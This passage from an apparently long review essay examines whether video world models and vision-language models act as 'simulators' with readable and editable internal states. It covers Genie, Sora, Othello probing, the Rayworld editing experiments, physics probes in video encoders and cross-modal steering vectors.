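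OpenAI predicts that video models will become accurate, whereas janus classifies models by how they were trained. A model that has learned the wrong laws is still a simulator in janus's sense, though its rollouts drift away from reality. Glass that shatters unrealistically in a generated clip is therefore evidence against OpenAI's claim but not against janus's. A video model that favoured scenes that are easy to predict would be a counterexample to janus's claim about goals, even though its clips could look flawless and so give no evidence against OpenAI's.

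Google DeepMind mainly wants simulators to train other systems, and it presented Genie 2 as a source of endless new environments in which agents could learn and be tested (Google DeepMind, 2024). Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an explainer for general readers, credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term "world model". The explainer emphasizes that the model produces all the dynamics of a scene, such as a ball that rolls when the user bumps into it, without a game engine.

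In a test with Genie 3, researchers gave a goal to SIMA, a separate agent, which then sent navigation actions to the video model. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. This resembles janus's point that the laws of physics don't take sides, except that SIMA acts on the simulation from outside, whereas the simulation generates a simulacrum by the same rule as its surroundings. Genie 3's role is similar to that of the predictor inside a reinforcement learner, which had all six of janus's properties. Genie 3 may therefore fit the definition of a simulator quite well while illustrating little about agents inside the simulation, which alignment researchers use the account to reason about.

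The latest version, announced on 27 October 2026, comes closer to that use. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, characters can now speak with the user and each other. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* gives the example of a student who enters a painting of a historical scene and asks the people in it about the event. Such a character can say something false or claim to want something, so the questions that the persona accounts raise about chat assistants also apply to it.

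But Genie 4 doesn't show what a model can learn from video alone, because language models help direct its simulations. In a robotics example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene unfolds. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, that monitors the scene, divides tasks into steps and checks whether each has been completed. If a simulated robot arm carries out a sensible experiment, the choice of steps may come from a model trained on text. Sora also depends partly on language, because OpenAI trained it on videos with detailed written captions and used GPT to expand users' short prompts.

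Google DeepMind also lists complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem for Genie 4, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter did for Genie 3. The simulator account's central example is one model that produces many agents with different goals. Even GPT-3 could do this in text, by writing both sides of an argument between characters with opposed goals, but leading video models still do it unreliably.

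### Does a predictor have to simulate anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, objects in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists a large number followed by its two prime factors. The author could start with the primes and multiply them. A model that predicts text from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, and simulating the author's mind wouldn't help.

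Other critics add that a good predictor may rely on problem-solving that has no counterpart in the process it predicts. An actor playing a medieval monk may think about camera angles and what she has read about the period, though the monk thought about neither. People who take "simulator" to mean that a network contains a working copy of a human mind may wrongly conclude that the network can never do better than the people who wrote its training data.

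Defenders reply that the simulation is the growing text and the network is only the rule that extends it. If so, the account doesn't cover how the network arrives at each token. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast is a useful comparison from outside language. It learned from decades of weather records, and it forecasts ten days ahead by predicting six hours at a time and feeding each prediction back in. Unlike traditional forecasting programs, it doesn't solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, but its forecasts still develop much as real weather does.

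This reply saves the account but makes it less informative. The game-playing program AlphaZero also takes a chess game from one position to the next, so critics ask what the word "simulator" adds. The best answer is that a predictor's behaviour depends on the start of the sequence it is given in a way that AlphaZero's doesn't. Given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, a model trained to predict human games should continue roughly as he would, while AlphaZero will try to win. Video models also pass this modest test, because they tend to continue a clip that starts like a wildlife documentary in the same style.

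Yudkowsky's objection has less force for unedited footage than for text, because the frames come in the order in which the events happened. It still applies to some clips, such as one of someone opening a safe, where the people who made the clip knew the combination and the model would have to guess it. But for most footage, a natural way to predict the next frame would be to track the objects in a scene and work out what happens to them next, though a model could use other methods. Sora starts from a grid of noise that covers the whole clip, so it doesn't have to work forwards in time. Genie 3 does generate frames in order, but when a user returns to a place after a minute, it uses information from a minute earlier, which it could get from old frames without keeping any record of what the place is like while it is out of view. Researchers can't tell which method a model uses from convincing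 clips alone, so they have to read its activations and change them.

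## Do video world models hold a state of the world that can be read and changed?

A conventional simulator, such as a game engine, keeps a list of where everything is, updates the list by a rule and draws the picture from it. This list is the simulator's state, and anyone with access can change an entry and see the picture change. If video models worked similarly, researchers could read what a model represents about a scene, including the parts out of view, and set up any situation they wanted to test. The best-known evidence that a model trained only to predict can work this way comes from a board game.

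### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style transformer on lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. A program had chosen each move at random from the legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn, and the best prediction was an equal probability for every legal move.

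A player needs to know the colour of every disc to tell which moves are legal. The list of moves doesn't show this directly, because a disc placed on move 3 may have flipped several times by move 30. Li and colleagues trained probes that recovered the board from the model's activations. They used the probes to change the activations as if one disc had flipped, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have memorized what follows them.

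These probes were small non-linear networks. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it looks for "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, rather than black and white. Adding a vector to the activations then flips a disc in the model's representation of the board.

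This result appeals to supporters of the mechanistic account because the colour of a disc corresponds to a direction in the activations, as Olah and colleagues had proposed for image networks, and because researchers could predict the effect of changing it. The result supports the simulator account less directly, because janus's definition doesn't cover what happens inside the network. But many people take "simulator" to mean that the model keeps track of the thing it predicts, and the Othello model apparently does.

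In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including T5 and LLaMA-2, and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. Since all seven are transformers, this shows only that learning the board doesn't depend on one particular transformer design. The models were trained on Othello moves rather than human writing, but they still learned by predicting the next token.

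### The same transformer in different worlds

An Othello board has a small number of exact states, while an object in a video can be anywhere and can pass behind something else. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) compared these two kinds of world using one transformer design with eight blocks and about 25 million weights. A separate copy was trained on 18 million sequences from each world. Every copy came close to the best possible prediction for its world, so a failed edit can't be due to poor training.

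Rayworld is a video-like world in which an observer looks into a flat, wedge-shaped area where two discs move in straight lines at constant speed. The observer casts 128 rays, each of which returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it misses both. A frame is therefore a single row of 128 pixels. Frames don't show depth directly, but a distant disc covers fewer rays than a near one, and one disc can hide the other.

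They also trained copies on three simplified versions of Othello. In the first, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. The second keeps the normal placement rule but removes flipping, and the third makes both changes.

Brodjian and colleagues edited the models in two ways. In probe steering, they trained a probe to predict the state from the activations, then changed the activations so that the probe predicted the state they wanted. They made the smallest sufficient change for a linear probe and took a hundred small steps for a non-linear one. In the second method, the inverse map, they trained a small network to predict the activations from the simulator's state, then overwrote the activations at one layer with its prediction. If the inverse map works where probe steering fails, the model can be controlled from the simulator's state, but the probe has not found the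 directions in the activations that control it.

### How to score an edit

An edit in Rayworld moves one disc to a new place. The simulator can then produce the correct next frame both with and without the move, which gives the researchers two frames to compare with the model's prediction. Let *e* be the prediction's distance from the edited frame and *u* its distance from the unedited one, counting only pixels that differ between the two. The score is

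Edit Index = (*u* − *e*) / (*u* + *e*).

The score is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world exactly and −1 if it matches the unedited one. At +0.4, the ratio *u*/*e* is 1.4/0.6, so the prediction is about 2.3 times as far from the unedited world as from the edited one. In Othello, the same formula compares legal moves.

An edit could also move the disc correctly but ruin the rest of the frame. A second score, Edit Fidelity, therefore measures the share of the error across the whole output that the edit removes. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its Edit Index is at least +0.4 and it removes at least a quarter of the error.

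The table gives the Edit Index for each world and a score for how well a linear probe reads the state. A probe score of 0 means the probe does no better than a fixed guess, and 1 is perfect.

| World | Probe score, trained network | Probe score, untrained network | Linear steering | Non-linear steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.98 | 0.58 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
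| Othello, adjacent placement | 0.95 | 0.67 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.99 | 0.58 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, normal placement, no flipping | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Standard Rayworld | 0.87 | 0.74 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, discs shaded like domes | 0.96 | 0.62 | −0.09 | −0.19 | +0.67 |

### Readable but not editable

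All three methods work in standard Othello. Linear steering reaches +0.82, so the prediction is about ten times closer to the edited board than to the original. In standard Rayworld, a linear probe reads the discs' positions and velocities with a score of 0.87, but linear steering reaches only −0.10, so the predicted frame is slightly closer to the original world than to the edited one. The inverse map reaches +0.59, so its predicted frame is almost four times closer to the edited world.

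Training raised the probe score only from 0.74, the score of a network with random weights, to 0.87. A probe can extract a good deal from even a random mixture of the recent frames. But the small gain from training doesn't explain the failure to steer. When the researchers shaded the discs so that every lit pixel depended on a disc's exact position, training raised the probe score from 0.62 to 0.96, and steering still failed.

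After linear steering in Rayworld, the probe's output can exactly match the position the researchers requested while the model still predicts the disc near its old position. A researcher who checked the edit only with that probe would have concluded that it worked.

Othello with normal placement and no flipping is an extreme case of a state that can be read but not changed. Every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so the square a disc occupies determines its colour. A probe reads the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, because it only needs information about which squares are full. But no edit works, since nothing required the model to represent colour separately from position.

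The version with adjacent placement and no flipping is harder to interpret, because legal moves still depend on colour. An inverse map fitted on all steps of the game fails, but one fitted only on step 20 reaches +0.86 when applied at that step. It also works at nearby even-numbered steps but fails at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is about to move. So the model does contain something editable that the map fitted on all steps misses, which shows that an edit can fail because of the method used.

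In standard Othello, edits made with the inverse map succeed only after the fourth and fifth blocks. Preventing the last two blocks from attending to earlier moves barely worsens the model's predictions, but doing the same to the fifth and all later blocks clearly worsens them. The model seems to build a representation of the board by the middle of the network and then use it to compute the legal moves.

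The Rayworld model has no such stage. When Brodjian and colleagues passed the activations at each depth straight to the output layer, they found a rough version of the next frame after three blocks and most of the finished frame after five. The model appears to shift its recent frames along and then refine the result, without forming an abstract record of where the discs are. The inverse map probably works by writing an approximation of this half-finished picture. That approximation captures only part of what is needed, since copying in activations from a run on the edited world's full history reaches +0.91.

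The architecture stayed the same, so the differences between worlds come from what the models learned from. However, the Othello model reads and predicts tokens, while the Rayworld model reads and predicts rows of pixels and learns from squared error. To check whether this matters, another model was trained on a coarse Rayworld with 8 rays, with each of its 421 possible frames turned into a token. Steering again failed on positions and the inverse map again succeeded, so next-token prediction is not what makes the Othello board editable.

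Every model in the study is a transformer, so the design can't show whether the architecture matters. Brodjian and colleagues point out that recurrent or diffusion models may behave differently, and that a harder world may be less editable for reasons unrelated to how a model represents it.

### What a predictor has to keep

Why would a model form a board for Othello but not a map of the discs for Rayworld? Brodjian and colleagues answer with an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of how to summarize processes for prediction. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that suffices for predicting the future as well as possible. Two histories belong to the same causal state if

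P(future | history A, inputs) = P(future | history B, inputs)

for every possible sequence of future inputs, meaning things set from outside such as the direction of a camera.

Two Othello games that reach the same board by different routes, with the same player to move, have the same possible futures. A model that predicts moves therefore needs to keep track of the board but not the order of earlier moves. In a version of the game where discs never flip and a disc's colour follows from its position, the model doesn't need to keep track of colours either. The simulator's state is always enough for prediction, so the causal state never needs more distinctions than the simulator's state contains, and it may need fewer. Even in a larger model, training on prediction wouldn't favour learning the omitted distinctions, because they wouldn't improve the model's predictions.

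On this view, researchers could make a model's state more like a simulator's by making more distinctions matter for prediction. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by showing each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The model had to prepare its activations before it learned the next viewpoint, then predict the next frame from those activations alone. Activations that only described how the discs looked from one side would help little. With 8 rays, linear steering rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and non-linear steering from −0.07 to +0.42. With 128 rays, linear steering rose only from −0.02 to +0.20, which is still a failure by the researchers' standard.

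The improvement also depended on restricting attention. When the model could attend to all earlier frames after it was given the viewpoint, linear steering fell to −0.79. A transformer with the usual access to its history can work directly from the old frames once it has the viewpoint, so it never has to summarize them. Architecture could therefore matter, because recurrent networks have to summarize the past at every step, which might make their states easier to edit. This experiment didn't include a recurrent network.

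The causal state also doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it determines which distinctions a model must keep but not how the model represents them. In another version of Rayworld, five observers around the edge watch the discs at once. Their views determine the positions so well that a small network can read them from the raw frames with a score of 0.98. Different positions should then lead to different futures, so the causal state should be nearly as detailed as the simulator's. Steering with the linear probe still fails, at +0.02. Brodjian and colleagues reply that the viewpoints never change, so the model never has to prepare for an unknown one. That may be right, but this explanation of the representation's form doesn't follow from the definition of the causal state.

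### Does an edit last?

A change to a game engine's state persists. In a transformer, an edit to the current activations affects the next prediction, but at the following step the model processes the original history again. On a small set of Rayworld cases, applying the inverse map once scored +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 one frame later. The one altered frame had almost no effect compared with all the earlier frames, which still showed the disc on its old path.

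Brodjian and colleagues got around this by rewriting the model's history. They calculated where the moved disc would have been at each earlier step, used the inverse map to write those positions into the model, and kept the frames it predicted as its new past. The edit then persisted. But the method requires working out past positions from the present ones, which is easy for discs moving in straight lines but infeasible for most real scenes.

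A recurrent network doesn't reread its history, so a change to its state can carry forward. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects and has a state of 192 numbers. They altered an object's velocity once by changing the state along only four directions, and the model continued the altered motion for twelve steps without further input. The result met their preregistered standard of success in at least two of three newly trained models.

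It is a more favourable case than Rayworld because the model received noisy numbers for each object's position and velocity rather than pictures, and its training data included examples of the same kind of edit. Edits to position also failed the tests of whether they left everything else unchanged. Recurrence may explain why the velocity edit lasted, but a fair comparison of the two architectures would need a recurrent model trained on Rayworld.

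### Physics inside video encoders

Rayworld is tiny, but *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines two large transformers trained on real video, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both learn from video with parts hidden. VideoMAE-v2 fills in the missing pixels, whereas V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed representation of the missing parts. The paper studies only the encoders, which turn video into activations. An encoder doesn't generate video, so nobody can edit its activations and see how the scene changes.

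The study used IntPhys, a set of paired video clips. One clip in each pair is normal and the other breaks a physical rule, for example when an object vanishes behind a screen or a cube turns into a cone. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, probes distinguished the two kinds of clip with about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2 showed the jump at the same relative depth. Smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 didn't show it reliably, so the jump isn't a general property of transformers trained on video.

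Joseph and colleagues then made clips of a single rolling ball to find out which quantities the model represents. Probes could read the ball's speed in the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from about the depth at which plausibility also became readable. The activation directions for motion and for plausibility were nearly at right angles, and their overlap was no greater than chance. The model therefore seems to represent the ball's motion separately for each purpose, whereas a physics engine would use one stored velocity for many purposes. The model might still use the direction of motion to judge plausibility, since the two became readable at about the same depth and linear probes could miss a non-linear connection between them.

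The two abilities do share some mechanisms. When the researchers prevented attention heads at this depth from attending to nearby patches and moments, the probe's score for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and its accuracy on plausibility fell from 78% to 62%. But recognition of objects in still photographs hardly changed. This is the paper's best evidence that the model computes something specific to motion at this depth.

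Direction of motion is also spread across many directions in the activations. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the activation direction it found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes could no longer detect the direction of motion. This took 40 to 50 rounds at the depth of the jump and up to 80 near the output. Steering along a single activation direction left an error of more than 80 degrees, while steering along all of them at once brought it below half a degree.

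They contrast this with language models, in which a single direction can control refusal. The comparison is a little unfair, because refusal is nearly a yes-or-no matter, while a ball can roll at any angle. A result from Rayworld hints that this matters. With 8 rays, non-linear steering rose from −0.07 to +0.46 when the probe had to identify one of a few categories of appearance instead of exact coordinates. But Joseph and colleagues cite a transformer trained on numerical simulations of physical systems, not on video, in which a few directions were enough to control a physical phenomenon. So continuous quantities don't always need many directions, and the training data or objective may be responsible for the difference.

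Their steering result also has the weakness Rayworld exposed. They measured success by the direction a probe read from the altered activations, but in Rayworld the probe's reading changed while the prediction didn't. A more convincing test would pass V-JEPA 2's altered activations to the part of the system that predicts hidden patches and check whether the predicted motion also changed.

The same problem is more serious in Alam (2026), *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, which claims to steer a smaller model, VideoMAE-base, towards judging clips as physically possible or impossible. Alam takes a direction from a probe at the sixth of the model's twelve layers, adds it to the activations, and uses the same probe to decide whether the judgement has changed. Adding the probe's own direction is bound to change its reading. Alam also reports that additions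 after the sixth layer have no effect and concludes that physics is located in the earlier layers, but a change in a later layer can't affect a measurement at an earlier one. The probe's accuracy was 70% at the sixth layer and almost the same at the first, so this model doesn't clearly show the jump that Joseph and colleagues found.

### Do video generators know more than they show?

Generators are harder to study than encoders because a diffusion model spreads its computation over many rounds of noise removal. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in a generator's activations between plausible and implausible events. Theirs is one of several recent studies to argue that video diffusion models encode more physical information than their outputs show, because probes can read physical properties from the activations better than from the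 inputs or outputs.

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes what this comparison shows. At every round, a diffusion model uses the activations that the probe reads to calculate an estimate of the clean result. If a probe does better on the activations than on the estimate, the estimate may still contain the same information in a form that is harder to extract.

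Ghorbani tested this on models that generate human movement from text, because one can calculate the physics of each estimate exactly. By the usual comparison, the activations seemed to predict balance and flight better than the estimate did. But after Ghorbani tuned all the probes in the same way, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved the prediction of either property by at most 0.01. One of the models, MDM, showed a gain of about 0.08 early in generation, which faded as the movement took shape, so the activations can temporarily hold somewhat more information about these properties than the estimate does.

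Most of this evidence concerns moving bodies, not video. In Ghorbani's one test on a video generator, Wan 2.1, a linear probe could not read the plausibility of a scene from the model's clean estimate, but could after a single fixed non-linear step. This result casts doubt on claims of hidden physics that rest on linear probes, but it is not enough to settle what video generators represent.

The generated clips provide another kind of evidence. According to Brodjian and colleagues, Kang and colleagues reported in 2025 that video generators predicted physical motion accurately in situations like those in their training data but did poorly outside them. A model that had learned the general law would have predicted accurately there too. Motamed, Culp and colleagues found in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) that how realistic a clip looks has little to do with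 whether its physics is right. Video generators have changed a great deal since, so neither study shows what the best ones can do now. The survey *World Models* (2026) still concludes that generators learn regularities, such as that objects usually fall, without treating physical laws as fixed constraints.

Text makes clips from commercial generators harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall because the model represents the physics of the scene or because the prompt mentions a falling apple. Comparing prompts that mention the fall with prompts that don't would not rule out the influence of text, because the model may have learned from captions in its training data that apples fall. Rayworld avoids this problem because its models are never given any text.

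### Predictors that agents use to plan

Some agents learn a small predictor of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. Such a predictor fits janus's description of a simulator as well as GPT does. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three of these agents on simple tasks, such as moving a cart so that the pole attached to it swings upright and stays there. They ran each predictor forward under a recorded series of actions and compared the activations it predicted with those the agent computed from what actually happened, scoring full agreement as 100%.

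Good performance on the task didn't require good predictions. One version of TD-MPC2, which trains its predictor partly on reward, received a single image at a time plus the true velocities at the start. Its predictions scored only 5% after 30 steps, but it earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 it earned with the full state. The parts of the system that choose actions may have compensated for the poor predictor. With the same kind of input, LeWM, which trains its predictor without reward, still scored 94% after 30 steps but earned a reward of only 195, probably because swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps to plan.

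The systems also predicted much worse from images than from the simulator's own numbers, partly because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. But LeWM could fail even when no information was missing. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave it all the numbers after passing them through a scrambling function that can be undone exactly. It solved the task with one layer of scrambling and failed with two. They present their results as counterexamples and deliberately left out video generators, so larger systems may do better. Still, since a predictor can fail on a cart and a pole with all the information available, a convincing clip of a kitchen is weak evidence that the model behind it has an accurate state of the kitchen.

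## Do findings about text models hold when the same model takes in images?

The Rayworld models never saw any text, whereas models that answer questions about photographs are usually built around a language model that has already learned from text. If a finding about text models also holds when such a model processes a photograph, the finding may not depend on text, or the model may first turn the photograph into something like text.

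### Two ways to let images in

Models that take in images usually join an existing image encoder to an existing language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in LLaVA 1.5, whose weights anyone can download. LLaVA's encoder, CLIP, turns a picture into 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image. A small network, the adapter, converts each vector into the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model receives these "visual tokens" followed by the words of the question. The language model holds more than 95% of the system's weights.

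This design keeps the transformer and barely changes the training objective, since the model is penalized only on the words of its answer and never has to predict an image patch. The data now include pictures, but most of the weights were still learned from text, and CLIP itself learned by matching pictures to captions.

In the second design, one transformer learns to predict sequences that mix text and pictures. A separate network turns each picture into a series of tokens from a fixed list, and the transformer processes these like words. This design does change the training data, because the model has to predict pictures as well as read them. But engineers can start this training from a language model's weights, so a model trained this way may not have seen pictures from the beginning.

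Neither design says much about next-token prediction or the transformer, because both designs keep them. They can only test dependence on text.

### A patch inside the language model

Neo and colleagues tested where LLaVA holds information about an object by replacing some of its visual tokens with an average token. They used photographs in which LLaVA could name an object, but not after they covered it with noise. When they replaced the tokens at the object's location and right around it, about 33 of the 576, LLaVA no longer mentioned the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it. On a separate set of questions, such as "What is on the bed?", 87% of the correct answers became wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens changed 2% of the descriptions and none of those answers.

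They also prevented the last position, where the answer begins, from attending to the object's tokens. Blocking this attention in the early layers made no difference, but blocking it in the middle-to-late layers cut accuracy to 82% of its normal level. Language models recall facts in a similar way, first building up information at the position of the subject and later moving it to the last position. The parallel is only partial, because blocking the attention in every layer still left 67% of normal accuracy. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer some other way, perhaps through the words of the question.

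The logit lens is a popular tool for examining what an image position holds halfway through the network. A language model ends with a matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to vectors from earlier layers to show which word each would produce if the network stopped there. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), applying it to the visual tokens that cover a plate gives nothing meaningful in LLaVA's early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. These words can't come from the question, because the question follows the image and no position can attend to later ones.

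Neo and colleagues were surprised that the method worked, since LLaVA isn't trained to make predictions at image positions. Even in the best layer for each picture, an average of only 23.7% of the patches on an object gave the right word in LLaVA, and 6.5% did in the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B.

Part of the shortfall comes from the tool. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that a visual token needn't resemble a word's vector at the start or end of a language model. They stored word activations from several layers while each language model processed about three million captions, then found the ones closest to each visual token. Across 15 vision-language models, this made 68% of visual tokens readable, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Visual tokens that had just entered the language model were often closest to words from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, where a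 word's vector already reflects its sentence. The adapter seems to skip the stage at which the language model works out what a word means in context.

The 68% comes from a generous test, in which a judge model counted a token as readable if any of its five closest words matched the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Two of the larger models that Krojer and colleagues tested reached only 33% to 35%.

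### Words for things that have no words

Both tools can describe a patch only in words. "White" covers many shades, and no common word gives the exact angle of a curve. A patch may therefore hold much more visual detail than the tools' output shows, whether that output is a word such as "plate" or nothing readable.

The words can also reflect what the language model tends to predict. According to *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens often decodes late-layer image patches as commas, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a component that text inputs have in common, it decoded the same patches as words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". Krojer and colleagues found that, for a picture of written text, the logit lens tended to return a plausible next word instead of the word in the patch.

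A correct word may also play no part in the answer. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found numbers at background positions that possibly referred to how many apples there were. When they replaced those tokens, the description stayed the same. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the words they read affect what a model does, so many of those words could have no effect, like the disc positions in Rayworld that probes could read but not change.

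### Features shared by pictures and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported neurons in a version of CLIP that each respond to one concept in several forms. The best known responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". The image network in that version was mainly convolutional, so such features don't require a transformer. They may well require text, because training on captions favors similar responses to a spider and its name.

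Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and on vision-language models. These have produced readable features in CLIP, but Krojer and colleagues consider the results inconclusive about how readable visual tokens are inside a language model. A more direct approach is to apply features found in text to image tasks. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering multimodal systems with vectors taken from their text-only language models improved accuracy on image tasks. The vectors were found using sparse autoencoders, probes and average differences between activations. Average differences gave gains of up to 7.3% on spatial relations and 3.3% on counting. Text-derived features can therefore influence how a model handles images, although higher accuracy doesn't establish that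 a feature means the same thing for text and images.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested meaning more directly in three mixed-sequence models. They computed a text vector for happiness by averaging the difference in activations across 100 pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They computed an image vector from AI-generated pictures, each edited so that the same person looked happier in one version and sadder in another. They then added each vector to the model's activations while it generated text or pictures, and a judge model compared the result with the unsteered version.

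The table shows the effect of using a vector from one medium in the other, as a percentage of the effect of a vector from the same medium. The percentages are averaged over models and groups of layers. Concepts are listed by how well they carry over from images to text, starting with the best.

| Concept | Vector from images, applied to text | Vector from text, applied to images |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 95% | 95% |
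| Colour | 88% | 97% |
| Depth | 82% | 93% |
| Chaos | 70% | 106% |
| Cleanness | 69% | 97% |
| Age | 60% | 145% |
| Size | 32% | 112% |
| Left or right | 1% | 8% |

Scores above 100% overstate how well vectors transfer between text and images. In two of the models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, vectors from images steered images poorly, which makes the text vectors look good by comparison. UniAR is the fairest test because its image vectors work well on images. In its middle layers, vectors from the other medium recovered 84% of the normal effect on images and 74% on text.

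Some vectors had effects that the examples used to build them didn't specify. Zeng and colleagues built one from pairs of formal and casual sentences, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". It made people's clothes in UniAR's pictures more formal. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter text with words like "blurry".

In UniAR's middle layers, activations for pictures and sentences occupy separate regions. After the component shared by all activations was subtracted, the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. The step from sad to happy still points in a somewhat similar direction in both regions, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). In Emu3.5, text vectors steered the model's pictures even though the text and picture vectors were nearly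 at right angles for every concept except colour.

Other findings transfer less well. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier studies where facts edited through text mostly failed to appear in generated images, and where a model used largely separate circuits for the same task in text and in images. For the mechanistic account, this means a direction can carry over from text to images even when the circuit that uses it does not.

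### Do separately trained networks converge?

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together, so it is unsurprising that they share some representations across the two. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that even image networks and language models that have never been connected increasingly organize the world in the same way. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. According to the summary in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), images and texts are partial views of one underlying reality, and as models grow and improve, their representations approach a common model of it, whatever their architecture, task or type of data. Barez and colleagues discuss the hypothesis together with universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks.

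The standard test uses pictures with matching captions. For each pair *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the *k* captions closest to caption *i* in the language model, and *B*ᵢ the *k* pictures closest to picture *i* in the image network. The score is the average overlap,

(1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*.

The score goes up if a caption about a lighthouse is close to captions about harbours and cliffs, and the lighthouse picture is close to the pictures paired with those captions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10. With these settings, two unrelated networks would overlap by about 1%.

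But researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With hundreds of combinations, the best match will be well above 1% by chance, and deeper networks have more combinations. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the captions many times, finding the best match each time, and counting only what exceeds those shuffled matches.

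Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance in this way. All 204 pairings of an image network with a language model still agreed more than expected by chance, most of them at p ≈ 0.002, the lowest value that 500 shuffles allow. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours persisted at every scale. Agreement about the overall arrangement of inputs also exceeded chance, but it didn't increase with model size. The same pattern appeared between language models and video encoders.

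Later tests also put limits on the hypothesis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models still match image networks better, provided the captions are clean and informative, but the match remains far below that between two networks trained on the same kind of data. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear map aligns existing image and language representations. They attribute this to the data and so expect it to persist however large models become. Even a linear adapter gave Krojer and colleagues readable visual tokens, but an adapter only has to carry over what captions mention, which could work even if a complete match is impossible.

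*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence is coarse, and that the hard cases are those where small differences in meaning matter. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical objection that correlations can't settle what an activation pattern represents. Suppose a pattern appears whenever a picture contains a horse, and also when it contains a cow on a dark night. The pattern might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Two networks could therefore match closely without representing the same thing.

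The most useful comparisons for testing dependence on text involve image networks such as DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. Any similarity between DINOv2 and a language model can't come from shared training text, but it could come from people, who choose both what to photograph and what to write about. The comparisons in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also can't show that architecture is irrelevant, because the image networks are all transformers too.

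### Refusal and misbehaviour when a picture is present

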